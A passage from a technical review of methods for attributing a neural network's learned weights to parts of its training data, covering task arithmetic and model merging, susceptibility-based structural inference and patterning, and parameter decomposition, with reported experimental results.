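*Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) describes a successor that does produce a single model. It averages the experts' attention layers, keeps their feed-forward layers as separate modules, and then fine-tunes the combined model. Fine-tuning improves the model but makes it harder to attribute its weights to particular branches, because every weight can now change in response to every branch.

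### Weight disentanglement

Adding task vectors works well only if each one leaves the others' tasks alone. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023), by Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, makes this condition precise and calls it weight disentanglement. Write f(x; θ) for the output on input x with weights θ, and τ_b for the task vector of branch b. The condition for task arithmetic is

f(x; θ₀ + sum of all τ) = f(x; θ₀ + τ_b) if x belongs to branch b

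f(x; θ₀ + sum of all τ) = f(x; θ₀) if x belongs to none of the branches

and it must also hold when the vectors are multiplied by scaling factors. On plant text, the network with all the vectors must behave exactly like the network with only the plants vector.

This condition is strict, and partly the wrong one for the proposal. It rules out help between branches as well as harm. If the network learns Latin species names from animal text and this improves its predictions about plants, it does not count as disentangled. The condition also does not involve joint training, so a sum of task vectors could satisfy it perfectly and still differ from the network the analyst wants to explain.

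One explanation for disentanglement starts from a straight-line approximation. If fine-tuning moves the weights only slightly, then

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ · ∇f(x; θ₀)

where ∇f lists how fast the output changes with each weight. Under this approximation, called the tangent space, the effects of task vectors on the output add up exactly. The network is disentangled if, in addition, τ_b · ∇f is zero on every input outside branch b.

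Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested whether this explains the success of task arithmetic in CLIP, a family of image-recognition models, by applying ordinary task vectors to the straight-line version of the network. Accuracy after addition dropped significantly, so the curved part of the network's response matters too. But the straight-line version kept a larger fraction of its accuracy on each task alone, and it was better at forgetting a task by subtraction. In a later account of this work, *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that networks fine-tuned in the straight-line form do better at task arithmetic than ordinary ones.

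The same work found that disentanglement emerges during pretraining, but how it emerges is still an open question. This makes task arithmetic a limited test of the proposal, because additive behaviour in a network that has already learned general features is weak evidence that it learned those features additively.

*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) offers a possible cause of disentanglement. It proves that a network is disentangled if different tasks use different internal features, and that this specialisation also makes weight vectors perpendicular. Its method, OrthoReg, encourages perpendicular weight vectors during fine-tuning and consistently improves task arithmetic. A developer could use OrthoReg to make a future network easier to split, but it does not help split a network already trained without it.

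### Reducing interference

When task vectors interfere, researchers usually alter them before combining them. TIES, a widely used method, keeps only the largest entries in each vector. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining entries to find the sign with more total magnitude, discards the entries with the opposite sign, and averages the rest.

Suppose that the plants vector has an entry of +0.5 for some weight and the animals vector has −0.3. TIES keeps the +0.5 and discards the −0.3. If we add a fungi vector with an entry of −0.4, the negative entries outweigh the positive one, so TIES discards the +0.5 and averages the other two to get −0.35. How much the plant text contributes to this weight therefore depends on whether fungus text is present. TIES often gives a better network than the plain sum, but it does so by adding interactions between branches that the sum does not have.

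Other methods raise the same problem to different degrees. DARE adjusts each vector independently, dropping entries at random and enlarging the rest. McClendon describes another group of methods that compares the main directions of the vectors and makes them more perpendicular, so each adjusted vector depends on the others. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) changes the training instead, fine-tuning only a selected subset of the weights for each task. This keeps the final step a plain sum, but the parts then describe a different training procedure from the usual one.

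Merging more often also helps. *Post-Hoc Merging is Not Enough* (2026) alternates between training copies and merging them, starting each new round from the merged network. In tests on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights, the loss across tasks fell over successive rounds for all the merging methods it compared. Merging by share-weighted average after every step of plain gradient descent is the same as joint training, and each branch's total change is then the sum of its updates. With more frequent merging, the branches' changes gradually come closer to adding up to the change from joint training, but each one also depends more on the other branches.

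### How closely merged networks match jointly trained ones

The most useful measurements come from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple Searching from Training*. They gave general training to a network of the Qwen3-1.7B design, which has 1.7 billion weights, then trained one copy of it on mathematics and another on code. They averaged the two copies in four proportions and compared each result with a network trained on mathematics and code mixed in the same proportions.

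The table gives the merged network's score as a fraction of the jointly trained network's, averaged over the four proportions. The weight change is the total absolute change divided by the combined absolute size of the weights before and after. The last column shows the actual code scores when code made up 20% of the mixture.

| Training text | Weight change | Maths ratio | Code ratio | Code score at 20% code, merged and joint |
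| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 billion tokens | 3.1% | 1.04 | 0.97 | 15.9 and 16.8 |
| 10 billion | 6.9% | 0.96 | 0.81 | 14.5 and 21.0 |
| 30 billion | 10.1% | 0.82 | 0.75 | 15.4 and 25.1 |
| 50 billion | 10.5% | 0.79 | 0.75 | 14.3 and 27.4 |

After short training, the merged network and the jointly trained network score nearly the same. After 50 billion tokens, the merged network scores more than a fifth lower on average. Li, Zhao and colleagues call the decline moderate, which is reasonable if the goal is to choose data with little computation. But as an explanation of the jointly trained network, a simple weighted sum of the changes leaves out a good deal of what the network can do.

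The average also doesn't show which branch does worse after merging. When code made up 80% of the training data, the merged network scored 33.2 on code after 50 billion tokens and the joint network scored 33.0. When code made up 20%, the joint network's code score rose from 16.8 to 27.4 during training, while the merged network's score did not rise. This would be expected if averaging scales a small branch down too far, although damage from the mathematics copy could contribute. A branch with a 2% share would probably do even worse.

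McClendon found no such gap in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. One copy of Qwen3-8B was trained on easy tasks in simulated phone apps, another on medium ones, and a third network on both. Merging the first two produced a network whose performance on 168 new tasks was not significantly different from the third's. But all the trained networks completed only 12% to 16% of the tasks, and the differences were only one or two tasks, so the test could easily have missed a real gap. The two branches also contained similar tasks at different difficulty levels, rather than different subjects.

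Merged networks can also do better than jointly trained ones. Tao, Vinken and colleagues (2025), in *Merge to Mix*, fine-tuned an image classifier on combinations of seven datasets and tested it on an eighth. The merged networks they selected averaged 58.7% accuracy, while networks trained on the same combinations averaged 52.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated datasets often damaged the classifier, and merging did less damage. The higher accuracy is useful to a developer, but it is as much a failure of additivity as lower accuracy would be.

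The length of training affects other tests in the same way. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), image classifiers trained for 2,048 steps averaged 90.0% accuracy on their own tasks, compared with 88.4% for those trained for 256 steps. But merging the 256-step versions gave about 3% higher accuracy with three common methods. The pattern was similar for language models with 220 million to 3 billion weights. Zhou and colleagues also found that merging classifiers after one epoch was competitive with merging fully trained ones. The gradients in the first five epochs pointed in similar directions, with cosines above 0.8, which may be why stopping early lost so little.

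How much long training harms the merged model depends heavily on the merging method. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) varied the training time of experts with 4 billion weights. With simple averaging, the merged model's mathematics score fell from 64.8% at a quarter of the standard training time to 20.3% at five times the standard. With TIES, it rose from 60.3% at a quarter of the standard time to a peak of 66.7% at three times. It seems that long training leaves useful knowledge in the separate changes, but simple averaging fails to combine it.

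Networks that are easier to merge, as larger ones are often said to be, are not always more additive. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, tested 10,866 merged models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, made from up to nine experts in mathematics, science and code. With all nine experts, the average loss was 0.739 at 0.5 billion weights and 0.430 at 32 billion. Much of this difference would exist without merging, because larger models predict text better. Their finding that merged models approach the performance of jointly fine-tuned ones is more relevant. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) also found that larger models were easier to merge, and that merging eight large experts often gave better results on new tasks than joint training.

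The effect of adding branches depends on what the researchers compare. Wang, Gu and colleagues found that the loss fell roughly as

loss = floor + A/(k + b)

where k is the number of experts and fitting sets the other symbols. Five experts gave about 85% of the improvement available from nine. By contrast, Touayouch, Fosse and colleagues (2025), in *DivMerge*, describe interference as getting worse with more tasks. Both can be true. A model merged from one expert has no extra training in the other eight subjects, so adding experts can lower the average loss even while the merged model falls further behind each expert in that expert's own subject.

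### Predicting the best data mixture

A developer can use merged networks to choose a data mixture if the mixtures that work well in joint training also make good merged networks, even if the merged network does not match the jointly trained one. The developer can train one copy of the network per branch, average the copies in hundreds of different proportions, and test each average without further training.

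Tao and colleagues checked this by training on every combination of their datasets. The correlation between the accuracy of merged and jointly trained networks was 0.78 for images and 0.57 for Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on combinations of six language datasets. Similarity to the target task was a much weaker guide to choosing datasets, with correlations below 0.2 for cosine similarity.

Wang, Tian and colleagues tested the method on a language model with 8 billion weights, using experts in four domains, each trained on 5 billion tokens. Across 12 mixtures, the rank correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.92 overall, ranging from 0.72 for language understanding to 0.98 for knowledge. The chosen mixture scored 58.4 on average, compared with 57.9 for one that engineers had tuned by hand at about 100 times the cost. In a separate test with mathematics and code, the scores of merged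 and jointly trained networks followed the same trends but differed by a consistent gap.

Li, Zhao and colleagues made a larger comparison of 96 networks, each trained on a different mixture of seven datasets. Copies trained on 30 billion tokens each predicted how the mixtures ranked with an average correlation of 0.81. Small training runs on the mixtures themselves needed more than six times as much text to do as well. With 15 datasets instead of seven, the correlation was 0.83. Among the best quarter of mixtures, however, it fell to 0.59 with seven datasets, and on general language tests it was zero because scores hardly differed between mixtures.

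These correlations are weaker evidence for additivity than they look. If every merged network scored exactly 25% below its jointly trained counterpart, the ranking would still be perfect. Li, Zhao and colleagues also got their best results from copies whose training text was half general text. Without the general text, the average correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.65. Mixing it in is sensible for prediction, but the "mathematics" and "code" changes then each include the effect of a large amount of general text. To begin separating out that effect, the analyst would need another copy trained on general text alone.

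Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, worked in the opposite direction, estimating the data shares from the finished weights. They fine-tuned two small language models, BERT and GPT-2, on known mixtures of categories such as news topics. They then took points on the straight line between the starting and final weights and measured how strongly each category's gradient pointed towards the final weights. A small network converted these measurements into estimated shares. The average error was as low as 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2, compared with 0.154 for guessing equal shares. The total weight change therefore contains usable information about its sources, though estimating ten shares or fewer is far easier than finding each branch's part of every weight.

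### What separate training leaves unexplained

Separate training splits only what the network learned after the copies diverged. In the main *MergeMix* experiment, the starting model had already trained on 2 trillion tokens, 400 times as many as each expert trained on afterwards. A fungi vector made this way would describe what a little more fungus text adds to a network that has already learned a great deal about fungi. Most of the fungi part, as the original proposal defines it, would remain in the starting weights.

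Starting the copies earlier would cover more of the training but also make the changes larger and the interactions stronger. Copies started from random weights would lack the general features that disentanglement seems to depend on. An analyst could instead make fresh copies at many checkpoints of the original run, train each briefly, and add up the changes. As the intervals between checkpoints shrink, this total also approaches the sum of updates.

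The experiments on merging also mostly compare scores or losses, which can match even when the weights differ. The analyst needs to measure the distance between the merged and jointly trained weight vectors and divide it by the distance that joint training moved the weights. A second joint run with the examples in a different order would show how much the weights vary by chance. If the merged weights are no further from the first joint run than the second run is, the remaining interactions are too small to distinguish from the randomness of training.

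## Measuring how each component responds to a shift in the data mixture

Recording updates, retraining and merging are all meant to show what a branch did to the weights. A method from statistical physics instead measures how one component of the network would respond if the data contained slightly more of a branch. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, call this response a susceptibility, after the quantity that describes how strongly a material magnetises in a magnetic field. In their analogy, the network is the material and the shift in the data is the field.

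The method rests on the hypothesis that structure in a network mirrors structure in its data. For example, if rare names often recur within a document, some part of the network should specialise in repeated names. *You Are What You Eat*, a 2025 position paper by Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, connects this idea to AI safety. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) cites it for the point that models with identical test results may behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. The hypothesis is weaker than the one the LessWrong proposal needs, because a network could mirror the structure of its data without having separate weights for each branch.

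### From a shift in the data to a covariance

Let q be the training distribution and q′ a probe distribution, such as code from GitHub. The shifted mixture is

q_h = (1 − h)q + hq′

When h = 0.1, a tenth of the text comes from GitHub and the rest from the original distribution. If the average loss is L on q and L′ on q′, the loss on the mixture changes at the rate ΔL = L′ − L as h increases.

Retraining on the mixture would produce one new network. Baker and colleagues instead consider a cloud of weight vectors around the trained weights w*, in which each vector w has a probability proportional to

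exp(−nβL(w) − ½γ|w − w*|²)

The first term favours weights that fit the data, and nβ sets how strongly. The second term keeps the distribution near w*. Bayesian statisticians call such a distribution a posterior, and it describes which weights remain plausible given the data.

The analyst then chooses a component, such as one attention head, and freezes all the weights outside it. The measured property, called the observable, is the extra loss from disturbing the component:

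φ(w) = L(w) − L(w*)

Let ⟨φ⟩ be the average of φ over the cloud. The susceptibility is the rate at which this average changes with h, divided by nβ:

χ = (1/nβ) × d⟨φ⟩/dh at h = 0

Shifting the mixture multiplies the probability of each weight vector by exp(−nβhΔL(w)), apart from a constant that keeps the total at 1. Vectors that do badly on GitHub code, compared with the original text, become less probable, and the others become more probable. If φ tends to be high where ΔL is high, its average falls. To first order in h, the change is −nβh times the covariance of the two, so

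χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL) = −(⟨φΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩)

Every average on the right comes from the original cloud, so nobody has to train on the shifted mixture.

In the one-weight network, the responses depend on the choice of observable. If the observable is the weight itself, shifting the mixture changes its average at a rate of −0.10 for animals, +1.90 for plants and −3.10 for fungi. Multiplying each rate by the branch's share and flipping the sign gives the influence-function estimates. If the observable is the extra loss, all three responses are zero, because the loss is flat at its minimum and a small move of the cloud's centre does not change the average loss to first order.

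The loss responds only if the probe text constrains the weight more or less tightly than the original text does. Suppose a fourth branch's loss is lowest at a weight of 1.10 and has three times the curvature. Shifting a tenth of the mixture to this branch raises the curvature from 1 to 1.2 and narrows the cloud. With nβ = 30 and no tether, the average extra loss falls from 0.0167 to 0.0139. In a network like this one, the susceptibility of the loss therefore measures how tightly a branch constrains a component, not how far the branch moved it during training.

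### Sampling the cloud

Nobody can average over every weight vector in the cloud, so researchers take samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise. At each step,

new w = w − ½ε × [nβ × gradient of L + γ(w − w*)] + √ε × random noise

where ε is the step size. The program records φ and ΔL as the weights wander, then computes the covariance from the record. Baker and colleagues ran four chains of 200 samples with nβ = 30, γ = 300 and ε = 0.001. Each component needs its own chains, in which only that component's weights move. They also ran chains in which all the weights move, and used these for the average of ΔL on its own.

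These settings give the tether a large role. It constrains the weights more strongly than the data does in every direction where the loss curvature is below 10. Where the data doesn't constrain the weights at all, each weight has a standard deviation of 1/√300, or about 0.058.

### Why there are no interaction terms

The probe can be as small as a single token in its context. Replacing L′ with the loss on that token gives a per-token response. Baker and colleagues prove that the response to any probe distribution is the average of the per-token responses over that distribution. If a head's response is −2 for code and +1 for legal text, its response to an equal mix of the two is −0.5.

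Per-token responses, unlike a tally of updates, can be regrouped into any set of branches after they are measured, which helps an analyst who has not yet chosen the branches. The drawback is that the responses are slopes at the current mixture. Because slopes add, the responses contain no interaction terms, even when the network learns something from the branches in combination.

An interaction between two branches would appear in the second derivative, as a three-way covariance among φ and the two branches' ΔL values. It could in principle be estimated from the same cloud, but such estimates are usually noisier than those of ordinary covariances. Like influence estimates, the responses can't serve as the parts in the target equation, because they sum to zero when weighted by the branches' shares.

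### The table of responses

Baker and colleagues arrange the responses in a table with data on one axis and components on the other. They then use principal component analysis, which breaks the table into a sum of simpler tables, each the product of one pattern over the data and one pattern over the components. Suppose one head's response is +2 to code and −2 to legal text, while another's is −1 and +1. The table is then the product of one data pattern (+1 for code and −1 for legal text) and one head pattern (2 and −1). Baker and colleagues call this method structural inference.

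They measured these responses in a transformer with 3 million weights and two layers of eight attention heads, trained on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text that includes code, emails, patents and scientific papers. They took 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets and made one table per layer. After they subtracted each head's average, a negative response meant that changes to the head that raised the overall loss also tended to make the token less likely. They interpret this as the head helping to predict the token, and a positive response as the head suppressing it.

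| Principal component | Variance explained, first and second layer | Pattern in the data | Pattern in the heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95.34% and 99.14% | Word endings, repeated sequences and closing brackets against word starts and spaces | All heads alike |
| 2 | 1.83% and 0.39% | Word endings against repeated sequences | The induction circuit against the other heads |
| 3 | 0.73% and 0.11% | Mainly closing brackets | Five heads, three of which earlier work had linked to bracket matching |

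The induction circuit is a group of heads that continue repeated sequences. If "the cat" appeared earlier in a text, the circuit makes "cat" more likely after the next "the". Earlier experiments had identified its five heads in this network, and the second principal component separated exactly these five from the other eleven. Baker and colleagues found the same separation in all four training runs they examined. The match was looser for bracket heads.

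The first principal component explains so much because the heads respond to most tokens in nearly the same way. Baker and colleagues interpret this shared pattern as a sign that the network has learned to divide text into words. Their estimator may also contribute to the pattern. For each token, it computes the average of ΔL from the chains in which all the weights move, so every head's response includes the same average, multiplied by a constant specific to that head. Putting the heads on a common scale removes most of the difference between the constants but leaves the shared average. In either case, less than 5% of the variation in the first layer and less than 1% in the second can distinguish the heads.

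### Which kinds of text produce similar responses

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) removed this shared pattern before looking for finer ones. They computed responses to 780,000 tokens in context for Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights, and grouped tokens whose responses were similar across the attention heads. They found 510 clusters.

Tokens clustered more by function than by spelling. An asterisk fell into one set of clusters when it meant multiplication and into another when it marked italics. Different words with the same role, such as "will", "must" and "should" after a subject, clustered together. Gordon and colleagues explain this by showing that a token's response is a weighted sum of the network's responses to underlying patterns in the data. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar weightings, so their responses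 are similar. The network can only separate tokens by patterns it has learned to respond to.

About half of the clusters (259) matched a feature that sparse autoencoders had found in Pythia-70M, a larger model from the same family. This is encouraging because the two methods work very differently, but a match required only that a feature be unusually active on a cluster's tokens. The clusters also stayed fairly well separated when Gordon and colleagues recomputed the responses with models of up to 1.4 billion weights. When they searched the larger models for new clusters, they found only 241 to 358, possibly because sampling gets harder as the number of weights grows.

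Most of these clusters are categories such as prepositions, variable names in equations and the closing tags of web pages, rather than topics such as plants, animals and fungi. Text about fungi would be spread across many clusters.

### Choosing data to produce a structure

A table of responses is only a set of correlations within a cloud of weights. Wang and Murfet tested whether it also predicts what happens when the training data changes. If dh lists small shifts in the mixture and dμ lists the resulting changes in the observables, then, up to a constant,

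dμ = χ dh

where χ is now the whole table. They chose the change they wanted and solved for the data:

dh = χ⁺ dμ

Here χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the table. It gives the smallest shift in the data mixture that produces the desired change to first order. Wang and Murfet call this patterning. If the desired change is the head pattern of one principal component, the shift is that component's data pattern.

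They first targeted the induction circuit in the 3-million-weight transformer. They used the second principal component to find the tokens most strongly tied to the circuit. They then trained networks from scratch with the loss on those tokens multiplied by 0, 1, 2 or 4, using four networks for each setting. With a multiplier of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form, and the responses to repeated sequences were about a tenth of their normal size. Multipliers of 2 and 4 made the circuit form earlier. Ordinary networks typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a multiplier of 4 often had three.

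This confirms that the table linked the circuit to the right text. The test is not very demanding, though, because anyone who knew what induction heads do could have guessed that ignoring repeated sequences would prevent them.

Wang and Murfet trained small transformers to decide whether a string of brackets was correctly nested. They left out of the training data strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. A network could then fit all the training data either by checking the nesting or by just counting the brackets. The left-out strings show which rule it learned, since a network that checks nesting gets nearly all of them right and one that counts gets nearly all of them wrong.

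To favour one rule, Wang and Murfet targeted the local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly the data constrains a solution. According to Bayesian theory, if two solutions have the same loss but different coefficients, λ₁ and λ₂, the odds favouring the first are roughly n^(λ₂ − λ₁) for n examples. With 10,000 examples, a solution whose coefficient is lower by 1 is favoured by about 10,000 to 1. Data that raises one solution's coefficient should therefore steer training towards the other.

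Wang and Murfet measured responses in 30 trained networks and looked for strings that affected the two solutions differently. One type was almost nested, with an extra pair of closing brackets at the end. The other had almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but the running count of closing brackets was higher for much of the string. Both rules reject both types, so adding them to the data does not directly indicate which rule is right. They trained 100 networks on each version of the data.

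| Training data | Average accuracy on the left-out strings |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 0.310 |
| With more almost-nested strings | 0.004 |
| With more almost-equal strings | 0.497 |

Both changes went in the predicted direction, and with the almost-nested strings all 100 networks learned to count. This is good evidence that the responses carry causal information about the data. But only the almost-nested strings worked for the predicted reason, by raising the coefficient of the nesting solution. The almost-equal strings were meant to raise the counting solution's coefficient, but they lowered both coefficients, and lowered the nesting solution's more. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a first-order prediction. The final accuracies alone would not have shown that the predicted explanation was wrong for the almost-equal strings.

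### Shifts without categories

The data can also be shifted along a continuous quantity instead of towards a category, as Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) did in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*. One of their networks, with 15 million weights, learned to generate grids of filled and empty squares in which a connected path of filled squares ran from bottom to top. For this network, they shifted the data by changing the density of filled squares.

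The response of the overall loss mostly reflected how far a density was from the middle of the training range. When the loss was counted only on squares that had to be filled for a path to exist, the response was instead larger at low densities, which suggested that sparse grids were better for learning about paths. Retraining confirmed this, since networks trained on mostly sparse grids learned to produce connected paths sooner. The size of the loss or of its gradient did not indicate this result as clearly.

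When the data has no natural parameter to vary, Hitchcock and colleagues introduce one, h. They choose any number ψ(x) that describes an example x, multiply the example's probability by exp(hψ(x)), and then rescale. For a network that predicted the motion of colliding particles, ψ was the total collision force. The response of the attention heads changed from positive to negative during training, as the error on colliding particles dropped rapidly, while the response of the whole network stayed flat. With text, an analyst could use the same method to score documents by how much they concern fungi, instead of sorting them into two groups.

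### Larger models

Measuring every head is expensive because each one needs its own chains. Baker and colleagues paid about $2,000 to analyse all the heads of Pythia-410M at one point in training, and about $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B.

The largest model in this report with its own computed susceptibilities is a version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, used it as a reward model, which scores answers to provide a chatbot's training signal. Reward models tend to favour long, heavily formatted answers. To reduce this bias, the researchers computed how each of 74,508 training comparisons affected the loss on a benchmark, then reweighted the comparisons and retrained the model. This took about 2,000 GPU-hours, even though the observables were only a few benchmark losses for the whole model, so the results don't map the model's components.

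Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on questions where the worse answer had the more elaborate style, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where the better answer did. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The researchers tried several targets and strengths before choosing this one, and they measured the improvement on the same benchmark they had used to define the target. On a separate benchmark, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

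One side effect let the researchers directly test whether a behaviour could be attributed to a category of data. On safety-related questions that a chatbot should answer, accuracy in the style-favoured cases dropped by 44.1 points. The researchers suspected 2,112 comparisons in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long, because the method had cut their average weight to 0.27. When they set these weights back to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank to 13.3 points and the reduction in style bias remained. Down-weighting this category, which contained less than 3% of the data, therefore accounted for about two thirds of the drop.

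The new weights also worked, without new measurements, on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, raising accuracy on the hard questions by 16.0 and 13.6 points. They raised it by only 2.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different design. Wang, Donoway and Murfet acknowledge that the shifts were far too large for the first-order theory to guarantee any of these gains. About 5% of the comparisons even received negative weights, so the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers in those cases.

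### Doubts about the sampling

Baker and colleagues call sampling quality their main limitation, and later work has not removed it. Wang, Donoway and Murfet note that a constant step size gives the sampler a lasting bias, and that the usual proofs of convergence probably don't apply to neural networks. Hitchcock and colleagues had to tune the step size, nβ and γ together to keep the sampling stable, and did not systematically study how much the results depend on these choices.

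*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports a more specific problem with estimating the local learning coefficient in Pythia-1B, which uses the same kind of sampling. Under standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When the tether was strong enough to prevent this, the samples reflected only the tether.

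They avoided the problem by making random changes to the weights that were small enough to preserve the network's predictions. When the changes were about 2.5% of a typical weight, the average rise in loss matched the prediction from curvature to within 0.04%. This suggests a trade-off for susceptibilities, because a narrow cloud describes the trained network but may reveal little that curvature does not, while a wide cloud includes networks that behave differently from the trained one. Results from a wide cloud could still be useful for choosing data, but the analyst could not be sure which network they describe.

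### Does gradient descent behave like Bayesian inference?

An analyst can compute a susceptibility no matter how the network was trained. To predict the outcome of a new training run, the analyst must also assume that gradient descent tends to find the solutions that Bayesian inference favours. Wang and Murfet say this assumption has some theoretical and experimental support but remains a hypothesis, and they count their own retraining results as further evidence.

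*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) offers a partial explanation. It shows that, among solutions with equally low loss, gradient descent with added noise drifts towards those where the weights can move in more directions without changing the loss. Bayesian inference tends to favour the same solutions. The result assumes a very smooth loss, so it does not cover networks with activation functions such as ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero. Ordinary training also gets its noise from the random choice of batches, which may not have the same effect as added noise.

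*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) raises a different objection. A susceptibility is an average over a cloud around the current weights. It doesn't record what the network does when training continues, so it can't show how much the response would vary from one continuation to another. The patterning experiments partly meet this objection, because Wang and Murfet trained many networks on each version of the data. But they checked which structures and rules emerged, not whether each head changed by the amount its susceptibility predicted.

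## Whether a branch leaves its trace in one place

Measuring an attention head's response to fungus text is useful only if heads are sensible units to study. The post that led to the proposal denies that they are. It calls studying either weights or activations "pretty doomed" because the world's imprints on a network have no reason to be concentrated in any one place among them.

The premise is plausible for the weights. A gradient step on one mushroom recipe changes a large fraction of them, and gradient descent has no mechanism for reserving a region for mushrooms. The disagreement in the discussion was mostly about what follows from this.

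### The replies and the author's answers

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, agreed that an imprint need not be located in particular entries of the weight vector. He thought this only meant that researchers had to find another representation of the weights, one that divides the learned algorithm into its natural parts. Such a representation could exist even though it might not line up with neurons, layers or attention heads.

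Suppose a network has only two weights, and that the plants part is (0.6, 0.8) and the animals part is (0.8, −0.6), so the trained weights are (1.4, 0.2). Both branches have changed both weights. But the two parts are perpendicular, so an analyst who measures the trained weights along those two directions instead of along the original axes finds exactly 1.0 from each branch. Whether the traces are separate therefore depends on which directions the analyst uses. The analyst can't work out those directions from 1.4 and 0.2 alone, and needs more information about either the training data or how the network uses its weights.

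The author answered that the more complicated algorithms of language models need scaffolding, the software that runs a model repeatedly. Even writing a sentence requires feeding each new word back into the network. Another participant called this a reasonable but different argument, since one could still understand a single pass through the network. That seems right, and the need for scaffolding limits how much any split of the weights could explain, whether by mechanism or by branch.

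A further reply accepted the claim about weights but rejected it for activations. The pressures that make a king important apply in some situations and not in others, so a network predicts text about kings better if it can tell these situations apart. Many later inferences depend on the distinction, and sharing one feature among them is more efficient than having a separate, incomplete copy for each. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, asked how the author's view fitted with the abstract features that Anthropic had found in its model Claude 3 Sonnet.

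The author replied that those are features of words and text, not of reality. A "king" feature might represent any of four things: the conflicts that give rise to kings, a king's whole effect on a kingdom, the physical king, or symbols such as the word "king". The author thought that language models certainly represent the symbols, but that they don't represent the whole effect because they have seen only scattered pieces of it. In this view, a fact about the world reaches the network as many fragments, some of them through human writing, and each fragment leaves its own small trace. The network can handle the fact because the traces together track it, although no single representation does.

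This defence makes the original claim much weaker. If the goal is to explain why a model predicts one word rather than another, features of text may be exactly what the explanation needs. The proposal also relies on features of text once its branches are categories of text.

Another participant questioned whether "spread out" implies "doomed", since neuroscientists study brains even though nothing of interest sits in a single cell. The author agreed that researchers could find many facts about features but doubted that those facts would matter, and was also pessimistic about neuroscience.

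The proposal depends less on this dispute than the post suggests. A fungi part can be well defined, and a developer can subtract it, however widely it is spread. Localisation still matters because a trace that occupies a few components is easier for a person to read, and an analyst without a record of training might be able to find it from the network alone.

### Splitting the weights by mechanism

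Parameter decomposition attempts to find the kind of representation that Bushnaq described. Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Stefan Heimersheim were joint first authors on the paper that deals with attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025) is about this method. Each of APD's vectors has as many entries as the weight vector. The method chooses them so that each is as simple as possible and the network needs as few as possible on any one input.

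Full-length vectors take up a lot of memory. For a network of 67 million weights, 10,000 of them would need about 2.7 terabytes at four bytes per number. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), also from 2025, uses smaller pieces called subcomponents. Each belongs to a single weight matrix and is the product of two vectors, u and v, so the matrix is

W = sum of u_c v_cᵀ over all subcomponents c, plus a small remainder

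A subcomponent measures how far an input x points along v and outputs u scaled by that amount. If x is perpendicular to v, the output is zero. A matrix of 3,072 by 768 has about 2.4 million entries, but one of its subcomponents takes only 3,840 numbers to specify. Subcomponents from different matrices can be added together to form a full component.

SPD also trains a second network to estimate how important each subcomponent is at each position in a text, from 0 (not needed) to 1 (essential). SPD checks these estimates by shrinking the less important subcomponents by random amounts and comparing the outputs before and after. Subcomponents with importance 0 may each be removed completely, partly or not at all, and the output should stay nearly the same for every combination.

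The test must remove the supposedly unneeded subcomponents in every combination because their effects can cancel. Suppose one adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so if the test only removed them all together, both would be classed as unneeded. Removing just one changes the output by 3, so both affect it.

Random choices will often miss the worst combination. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey therefore introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). VPD also uses gradient ascent to search for the combination that damages the output most. They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They left out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back, so the split covers about 28 million weights.

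The method had 38,912 subcomponents available and used 9,972. On average, the model needed 205 of these, or 2.1%, at each position in a text. When the researchers repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many available, the number in use stayed about the same. This suggests that the number reflects something about the network, unlike the number of branches, which the analyst chooses.

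Adding up all the subcomponents without the remainder raised the model's loss only from 2.71 to 2.72. Keeping just those with an importance above 0.1 raised it to 2.95, the level the original model had reached after about 11% of its training. So the full sum is nearly exact, but it is much less accurate to say that a few subcomponents are enough on each input.

The search for damaging combinations also showed that removing certain combinations of subcomponents the method marks as unneeded can do a lot of harm. After 20 search steps, the output differed from the original by a KL divergence (a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ) of 0.83. After 160 steps, the divergence was 25.3, and the output had little to do with the original. Braun and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable.

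### What the subcomponents say about localisation

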